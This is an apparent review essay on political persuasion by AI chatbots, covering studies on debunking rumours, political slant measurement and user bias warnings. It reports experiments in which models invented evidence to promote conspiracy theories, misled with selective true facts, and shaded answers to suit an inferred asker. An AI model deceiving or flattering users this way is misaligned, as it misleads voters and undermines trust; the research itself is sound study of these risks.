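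The message still addressed the person's own reasons. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard article would work too. In the last 12 days before the 2024 American election, they gave 5,432 registered voters AI-written material about either inaccurate voter rolls or voting by non-citizens. Some read an article and others discussed the same content with a chatbot. A placebo group received material on unrelated subjects, such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two published articles with false or misleading claims about their topic, including one about thousands of non-citizens supposedly voting in Nevada, and rated how credible the rumours were.

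The article and the chatbot reduced confidence in the rumours about equally, and the reduction was still present among the 4,385 voters surveyed again the week after the election. The chatbot may have raised general trust in the election more than the article did, but this gain had largely disappeared by the second survey, when voters knew who had won. Only a tenth of participants, about 540 people, were in the article groups, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot.

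Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did find a clear advantage for conversation. Across three experiments, AI models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on political issues. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The message therefore had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect, respectively, which is within the range that *Just the Facts* reports. The advantage may come largely from the amount of information. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the models could fit in much more than 200 words, whereas Linegar and colleagues gave both formats the same content.

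A good article may therefore be enough when many people believe the same rumour for the same reasons, but a chatbot is more useful when their reasons differ.

The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found also faded more than those in the 2024 experiments. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. One possible explanation is that voters keep hearing from both sides during a campaign, while few people hear fresh arguments for a Moon-landing hoax. Another is that an opinion about a policy or candidate doesn't depend on a few facts in the way that belief in a conspiracy theory can. These results give little reason to expect a correction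 on a current political dispute to keep its full effect for two months.

### The same method can instil falsehoods

The main objection to these conversations is that a chatbot can be persuasive whether or not it is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. An automated check of the theories in the first three experiments rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant pushing people away from the truth.

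| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When allowed to lie, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The standard version of GPT-4o supplied such evidence as readily as the version without safeguards.

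People did not seem to notice. In the first two experiments, they rated the two kinds of chatbot as about equally unbiased and gave the one promoting the conspiracy higher marks for argument quality. With all four experiments combined, the ratings favoured the debunking chatbot instead. Still, a chatbot that seems neutral can mislead, and friendly conversation may add to the danger. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Liao and Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong.

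Accuracy matters more when a chatbot is persuasive, because a mistake can move people as far from the truth as a correct answer moves them towards it. If a chatbot moves belief by 12 points in whichever direction it argues, as GPT-4o roughly did, and takes the correct side nine times in ten, it moves people towards the truth by 9.6 points on average (12 × 0.9 − 12 × 0.1). The average falls to 6 points if it is right three times in four, and to zero if it is right half the time.

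This calculation assumes that a chatbot is as convincing when it is mistaken as when it has been told to lie. A mistaken chatbot might be less convincing because it hedges more, or more convincing because it has found real web pages that repeat the error. The experiments with deliberate deception can't show which, although unintended errors are probably the more common problem for people who ask chatbots about political claims.

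### Persuasion and accuracy can pull apart

A company or campaign can make a model less accurate without telling it to lie. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

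Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. With open models from Meta, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training in ways that outsiders can't see, so it's unclear which change was responsible.

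The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, models that made more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones didn't increase persuasion. A model that tries to make 25 factual claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. If so, a chatbot could make only accurate claims and still be almost as persuasive, as long as it had enough of them.

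Instructing a chatbot to be truthful doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a commentary on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that persuasion by AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because the models' knowledge varies by topic. A chatbot that fact-checks political claims could therefore treat the parties differently even if no one told it to. Participants in the experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might differ in real campaigns.

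### Replies to the objection

One reason Costello, Pelrine and colleagues give for optimism is that the damage is reversible. After the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction was mandatory and came within minutes. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never see a correction, or may see it weeks later from a source they don't trust.

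They also found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in false belief by about two-thirds and hardly changed its ability to debunk conspiracy theories. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was asked to promote, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

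GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements. It raised belief by 4.6 points by emphasising suspicious facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Checking claims one by one doesn't catch this, because each claim can be correct while the conclusion is false. These experiments also don't show that a model that refuses to promote a famous conspiracy would refuse to give a slanted account of crime figures. The companies also decide which safeguards to apply. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims in support of the conspiracies 41% of the time, Grok 4 82%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 less than 4%. All four models have since been superseded, so these percentages do not describe current ones.

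Even without safeguards, chatbots were more effective in some ways when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The difference was larger for what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. After a debunking conversation, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by at most nine points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately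 believe. The experiment measured only intentions, since nobody posted anything.

The participants in these four experiments were unsure about their theories, whereas those in the original 2024 experiments mostly believed theirs. The results therefore don't show whether a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic of a falsehood, or how easily it could make a mild believer more extreme. Party identification did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, but the chatbot had no stated politics that participants might have objected to.

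All of these studies also paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with an AI. The result for single messages suggests that a short exchange could still have much of the effect if it answered the person's own reasons with specific evidence. But Grok's public replies are often two sentences long, and the person who tags it under a post has usually not explained why they believe the claim.

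## Do chatbots lean, and do people think they do?

The chatbots in most of the dialogue experiments had no stated politics. But the ones people use every day have well-known owners and vocal critics, so a user may have decided which way a chatbot leans before asking it anything. Calling a chatbot "biased" can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

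### Slant, partisan error and perceived alignment

Measured slant is the political lean that a chatbot's outputs show on a specified test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Both showed a strong slant on this test, but neither made a factual error, because the question has no factually correct answer.

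A chatbot shows partisan error if it gets one party's factual claims wrong more often than the other's. For example, it might call one in ten true Democratic claims false, but three in ten true Republican ones. Peters and colleagues found something close to this when Qwen scored lower on Die Linke, although that result concerned the party's positions, not its factual claims.

Perceived alignment depends on the user. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, everyone used the same model, but seeing a short message before the conversation made more participants think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

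None of the three implies another. A person who opposes the death penalty can still report murder rates correctly, and a model's opinions seem to be an equally poor guide to its judgements. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, told models to play political roles and found that the effects on other tasks varied with the task and the dataset, and did not follow simply from a model's position on a political questionnaire. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, although left-leaning models might be expected to make the opposite mistake.

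An accurate chatbot can also look partisan. Suppose politicians from two parties each make 100 checkable claims, and a chatbot correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones from each party.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 20 |
| True claims | 60 | 80 |
| False claims the chatbot calls "false" | 36 | 18 |
| True claims the chatbot calls "false" | 6 | 8 |
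| All "false" verdicts | 42 | 26 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 14% | 31% |

Party A's supporters can correctly complain that the chatbot calls their side's claims false much more often, and Party B's supporters that nearly a third of the "false" verdicts against their side are mistaken, even though the chatbot treats the parties identically. Equal numbers of "false" verdicts wouldn't prove fairness either. To call 30 of each party's claims false, the chatbot would have to miss at least ten of Party A's false claims and wrongly reject at least ten of Party B's true ones.

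To find partisan error, researchers therefore have to compare error rates on true and false claims separately for each party, using verdicts from graders whom both sides accept. Forum AI's test of four chatbots comes fairly close to this. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right. But these counts of errors and bias are separate, so they don't show whether the factual errors helped one party.

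### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure a model's slant by giving it a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements and scores respondents on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of real survey respondents. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) did both with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test whether the distribution of each model's answers was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Every model was closer to Democrats on most questions (57–63%), and on 75–82% of the questions that divided the parties most.

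Törnberg and Schimmel then began each question with a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Among the 500 most divisive questions, the share on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. They think the models infer who is asking and adjust their answers to suit that person. When they asked the models what the person asking an ordinary test question wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe that person, the models nearly always mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

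This is good evidence that a questionnaire score isn't a fixed property of a model, but the explanation is less certain. The models were already so close to Democrats that they had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also note that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right, which they consider a sign of accommodation. But there were only six models, and the most left-leaning ones had more room to move right, so I would expect a similar pattern under several explanations.

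In Chatterjee's tests, eight models answered under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and format all significantly affected where a model scored. The left lean in these tests is probably real, but the results add to the doubts about treating a single score as a model's exact position.

Convovo's forced choice has a similar weakness, because few voters tell a chatbot not to hedge. OpenAI also objected to the use of its developer interface, as it had with Full Fact. An audit of real accounts supports that objection. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts, between 31 October and 3 November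 2026. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

The audit also tested whether ChatGPT adjusts to real users. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the slant of the answers without being told which setting produced them. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This was far smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel produced, probably because most users don't announce their party before asking a question. Individual answers could change much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote Democratic with it on. The figures are preliminary, and they don't show how far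 ChatGPT's answers lean overall because they measure only the effect of memory.

### Paired prompts

AI companies prefer to test whether a model helps both sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on one topic from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Another model compares the answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

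A Claude model graded the answers in both cases. Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 grade some of the 2025 answers, and the two models agreed 92% of the time, more often than human graders had in a similar exercise (85%). But two models that miss the same kinds of slant would also agree. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The 2025 comparison was also somewhat uneven, because Claude ran with standing instructions that asked for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

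For fact-checking, the bigger problem is that equal treatment isn't always accurate. Some of Anthropic's prompts are about what research supports a position. If most of the research supports one side, an accurate model will give that side a stronger answer, and may score lower as a result. A model could also score well by writing equally good propaganda for every side, so a high score is little help in predicting the verdict it would give on a disputed statistic.

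For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally liberal questions biased the answers more than emotionally conservative ones did.

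The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share among political responses could be much higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1% of the political ones could be biased. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, although a chatbot needs search to check recent claims. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, which OpenAI updated in October 2026, promises political neutrality and refers to the 2025 evaluation, but gives no new score.

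### Ratings by readers

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs and rated their slant, without knowing which model had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

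When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models compared, which is hard to explain as partisan grievance.

The method's weakness is that it relies on readers' impressions, and a reader with a misperception may find an accurate answer slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall largely avoided this problem by asking about values, where no answer is correct, so their results don't show whether the same models favour one side when they judge facts. They told Fox Business that they wanted to learn how users perceive the models' default slant, not to assess the companies' motives.

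Hiding the models' names was sensible, but it meant that raters judged only the text. Their ratings therefore don't measure perceived alignment, which also depends on what people have heard about a chatbot and its owner. A Republican who knows Grok as Elon Musk's chatbot might place it on the right but rate its answers as left-wing when its name is hidden.

Supporters of both parties rated the answers they considered unslanted highest in quality, which Hall takes as a sign that people want neutrality. The finding is encouraging, but people may also call an answer unslanted because they like it. Experiments that let users choose between left-wing and right-wing chatbots are a harder test of whether people want neutrality.

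### Measurements from 2026

Tests of newer models don't all find the same lean. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports a Washington Post test in which leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments on controversial questions. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found most models near the centre. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the positions of Swedish parties. No party clearly benefited, and GPT mostly produced neutral texts. Grok was the exception, differing sharply from the others on migration, crime and gender.

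These results may be compatible, because an answer's slant depends on which country's parties it is compared with. The middle of Swedish politics is to the left of the American middle on subjects such as taxes and health care, so the same answer could look centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

Grok's results are harder to compare. American readers thought it leaned left in 2025, but a year later it chose Republicans in nearly every race. xAI had released new versions by then, and picking a candidate is a very different task from discussing the death penalty. Grok's web searches may also have contributed. In Convovo's test, they returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%.

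### Partisan sites that look like local news

A chatbot with no political leaning of its own could still pass on the slant of its sources. NewsGuard tested this in September 2026 with "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites made to look like independent local newspapers. It asked seven chatbots questions based on recent election coverage from six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and 7.7% cited only these sites in their text. Only one answer mentioned that such a site was partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes these results from a Politico article by two NewsGuard analysts.

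The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8%, and lowest for Grok, at 29.2%, a difference of only ten answers because each chatbot gave about 24. More importantly, NewsGuard deliberately asked about stories these sites had covered, so the audit does not show that half of all election answers rely on them. It does show that chatbots often fail to recognise or disclose a disguised partisan source when their searches find one. Users who open the link may not recognise the source either, because the page looks like a local newspaper.

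The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts caution that this may be because the left-leaning sites publish more often. If so, the chatbots would give users more left-leaning material even without a bias toward it, and an opinion questionnaire would not detect this.

### What the public thinks

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites 8% from the Pew Research Center and 40% from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Many others see AI answers without seeking them out. In a 2025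 Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. None of these figures measures trust, since people can consult a chatbot and believe little of what it tells them.

In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked American participants to choose one of five descriptions of ChatGPT, from a strong left-wing bias through "relatively neutral" to a strong right-wing bias. Among those who had read no warning about bias, most had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their own party.

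This is a rough guide to what the public thinks. Participants were asked the question after ChatGPT had argued for three rounds against something they believed about the economy, which may have affected their answers. The published comparison also leaves out people who answered "don't know", so opinions look more settled than they are. Even so, the lack of strong views suggests that many Americans had not yet decided where ChatGPT stands politically, and that politicians and companies could still influence their view.

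### How chatbots became a partisan subject

Democrats were criticising biased algorithms before ChatGPT existed. In January 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote that when people don't address human bias, "that bias gets automated". She was concerned that programs learn prejudices from data people produce. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite later research by Fang and colleagues that found gender and racial biases in models' summaries of political news.

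This complaint differs from the claim that chatbots favour Republicans, and it needs a different test. One is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model's mistakes follow stereotypes about characteristics such as race, sex and age. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 were close to zero, which is reassuring about obvious stereotyping. But the questions describe simple invented situations, such as which of two people at a book club was forgetful. A model could answer them all correctly and still describe a Black candidate less favourably in a news summary.

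On the right, the main complaint is that chatbots are "woke", or socially progressive. Musk said in April 2023 that woke training data had given AI a left-wing bias, and called for a "TruthGPT". In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", meant to keep such systems out of government use. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. By December, Reuters was reporting that the government would require its AI vendors to measure political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their own measurements that autumn. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's standing instructions to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms.

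Supporters of the order have a reasonable case on opinion questions. Researchers using several methods have found a left lean in most of the models tested in the United States, and Democratic readers notice it too. Even a mild slant could matter if millions of people get political information from the same few systems. The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that chatbots are unfair to Republicans about facts.

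Critics of the order worry about who would define neutrality. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Hall warns that a government demand for neutral AI could turn into censorship. A company that fears accusations of bias may also resort to false balance. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but a chatbot that was as reluctant to reject a popular falsehood would be useless as a fact-checker.

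Grok's history, including xAI's July 2025 instruction about media bias, shows how much an owner can change a chatbot. Musk has promised to make Grok politically neutral, but Hall describes hasty changes that led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and adopt extreme views. Musk's supporters can reply that every company shapes its model's answers and that he is open about wanting an alternative to other chatbots. That is a fair point about transparency, but it doesn't make Grok's answers more accurate.

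By February 2026, activists on the left had their own campaign, QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison link it to growing political donations by AI companies and their executives. Less than a year earlier, readers from both parties had rated OpenAI's models the most slanted towards Democrats. A Democrat who learns about the donations may now see ChatGPT as aligned with Republicans, even if its answers haven't changed.

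## Experiments that warn users the chatbot is biased

A Democrat who thinks ChatGPT favors Republicans may give its corrections less weight. Goel and colleagues had only measured how objective people considered AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned some participants to read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, DiGiuseppe reports that a pilot with 500 Americans suggested that warning users that a chatbot is biased weakens its influence without removing it. The full experiment, with 2,144 Americans, ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026.

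### Six economic beliefs and four messages

Participants began by choosing between two opposing statements on each of six economic questions. One statement in each pair expressed what DiGiuseppe and Robison call a misconception, a view at odds with the consensus among academic economists:

- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
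- Every job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Participants then rated how much they agreed with their chosen statement, from 0 (none at all) to 4 (a great deal). In the initial sample, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. Each of these people discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The model had instructions to win them over to the economists' view with the most persuasive arguments and tone it could find, but without inventing evidence. Afterwards, participants answered the same question again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

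A randomly chosen quarter of participants saw no message before the conversation. Another quarter read an undirected warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral, with advice to treat its answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party and might bias its answers.

The last group read a stronger warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party, and they saw one of him with Trump at the White House.

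The photographs and the facts about Altman were genuine, but each side saw only the part of his record likely to annoy it. Someone who read both versions would have little reason to expect a bias in either direction. The claims about training data are less well supported, since Republicans read that the data leaned left and Democrats read that the same model's data leaned right. At the end, DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive.

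### How much persuasion the warnings removed

Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on the five-step scale. After the strong warning it fell by 0.86 points, so

reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. After the lighter warning the fall was 0.93 points, a reduction of 23% (9% to 35%). The two results are too close to show whether the material about Altman added anything.

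The chatbot therefore kept nearly three-quarters of its effect among people who had just read that it was biased against them. But about a third fewer of them changed their minds completely, meaning that they ended up either not agreeing with the misconception at all or preferring the economists' statement. The share was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% after the strong warning.

The 28% may be slightly too low. Everyone discussed the belief they were being measured on, so there was no comparison group to show how far these high ratings would have fallen without that discussion. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who discussed an unrelated topic lowered their belief by about a tenth as much as those who discussed their conspiracy theory. If a tenth of the 1.20-point drop would have happened anyway, the conversation caused 1.08 points of it, and the warning removed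 about 31% of that.

The undirected warning made almost no difference. After adjustment for topic and starting belief, agreement ended only 0.03 points higher than with no message. The margin of error rules out a reduction much larger than 0.2 points, or about 17% of the chatbot's effect. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one.

The experiment can't show whether people react only to a bias against their own side or to any bias, because no participant read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The undirected message didn't claim that ChatGPT had any particular bias, and much of it was reassuring. It said that the training data were diverse and that companies worked to reduce bias. Separating the two effects would take a comparison with a chatbot on the user's own side, which He and colleagues included in their study.

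### Democrats, Republicans and the arguments they made

The strong warning had a larger estimated effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). A real difference is plausible because Republicans were already more suspicious of ChatGPT, so they had less to learn from the warning. After reading a party warning, Democrats and Republicans no longer differed significantly in how often they saw a hostile bias.

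If that explanation is right, warnings could have smaller effects in later experiments because more participants would already suspect the chatbot of bias. The chatbot would then have less influence even on participants who get no warning, and comparing them with the warned group would not reveal that loss.

The effect also didn't vary detectably with how strongly people identified with their party, how much they disliked the other party, how much they trusted AI, or how much they thought they knew about the topic. The estimates were large for four of the six beliefs and close to zero for the other two, but the groups for each topic were too small to tell whether this difference was real.

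Comparing beliefs that match a person's party with beliefs that don't is more revealing. If a Republican supports rent control, a supposedly left-leaning chatbot that argues against it is going against its expected bias, so under Bayes' rule its argument should count for more. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the belief matched the party's usual position. This suggests people trusted the chatbot less in general, without working out which of its arguments the supposed bias would explain. The evidence is tentative because splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise.

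The transcripts give some idea of how people resisted. A second model, GPT-5 mini, read pairs of conversations and picked the person who argued more. Each conversation went through about 30 such comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores, much as a chess rating comes from wins and losses:

chance that the judge picks A over B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

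The researchers scored dismissiveness the same way and counted the words each person wrote. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than quiet discounting of a dubious source.

The transcripts are weaker evidence of motive than that suggests. Under the judge's instructions, demanding justification counted as argumentative, but a fair-minded person who suspects bias should demand it. The order of events is also unclear, because someone still unconvinced after the first reply has more to argue about in the next two.

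### Warnings that mention no party

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade, rather than a warning about the chatbot's politics. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle. Some people in the second experiment also learned which answer the chatbot would push them towards.

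Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone cut it by 45.9%, though its effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment.

The warnings had a small absolute effect, preventing about two points of attitude change on a 100-point scale. That is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. This differs from the estimate of "about half" because people moved much further on some topics than on others, so averaging percentages across topics gives a different result from averaging points. The estimate of "about half" is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

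*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides independent support. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions, including the order to hide that goal.

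Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with both the label and the instructions. The researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without it, at least 98% said so afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this evidence suggests that telling them does little on its own to protect them from persuasion.

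Seeing the instructions also made people argue more with the chatbot in their heads, although the notice didn't mention any party. People may argue more when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them, so the extra arguing that DiGiuseppe and Robison found doesn't necessarily come from party loyalty.

Milder notices have had little effect in other studies. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers that AI information might be inaccurate or incomplete did not substantially reduce trust, and some people took them as a sign of honesty. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" labels on products were apparently not enough to make shoppers recognise a chatbot's sales pitch. The undirected warning about ChatGPT is more like these notices than like the one Orchinik and Rand used, which may explain why the two had such different effects. Telling users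 that someone may have instructed the chatbot to persuade them gives them a specific reason to expect one-sided evidence, while a warning that the system is imperfect could apply to almost any source.

### Why a disclosure can seem to do nothing

In the follow-up by Costello and colleagues, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on how much their belief fell. It fell by 9.1 points among the 132 people who were told this (the Overt condition), compared with 10.9 points among the 333 in the standard version.

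After adjustment for starting belief, the difference was 1.8 points less persuasion, with a 95% interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. A 28% reduction in the standard effect would be about 3.1 points (0.28 × 10.9), well inside that interval, and the estimate of 1.8 is slightly closer to 3.1 than to zero. Even a 48% reduction, about 5.2 points, falls within the interval. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a loss as large as the one after the party warnings.

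Costello and colleagues also calculate that their data are 6.5 times as likely if the disclosure made no difference as if it made one. This is weak evidence against a loss as small as three points, because the alternative in their calculation gave a lot of weight to differences of 10 or 20 points, which are larger than most or all of the standard effect.

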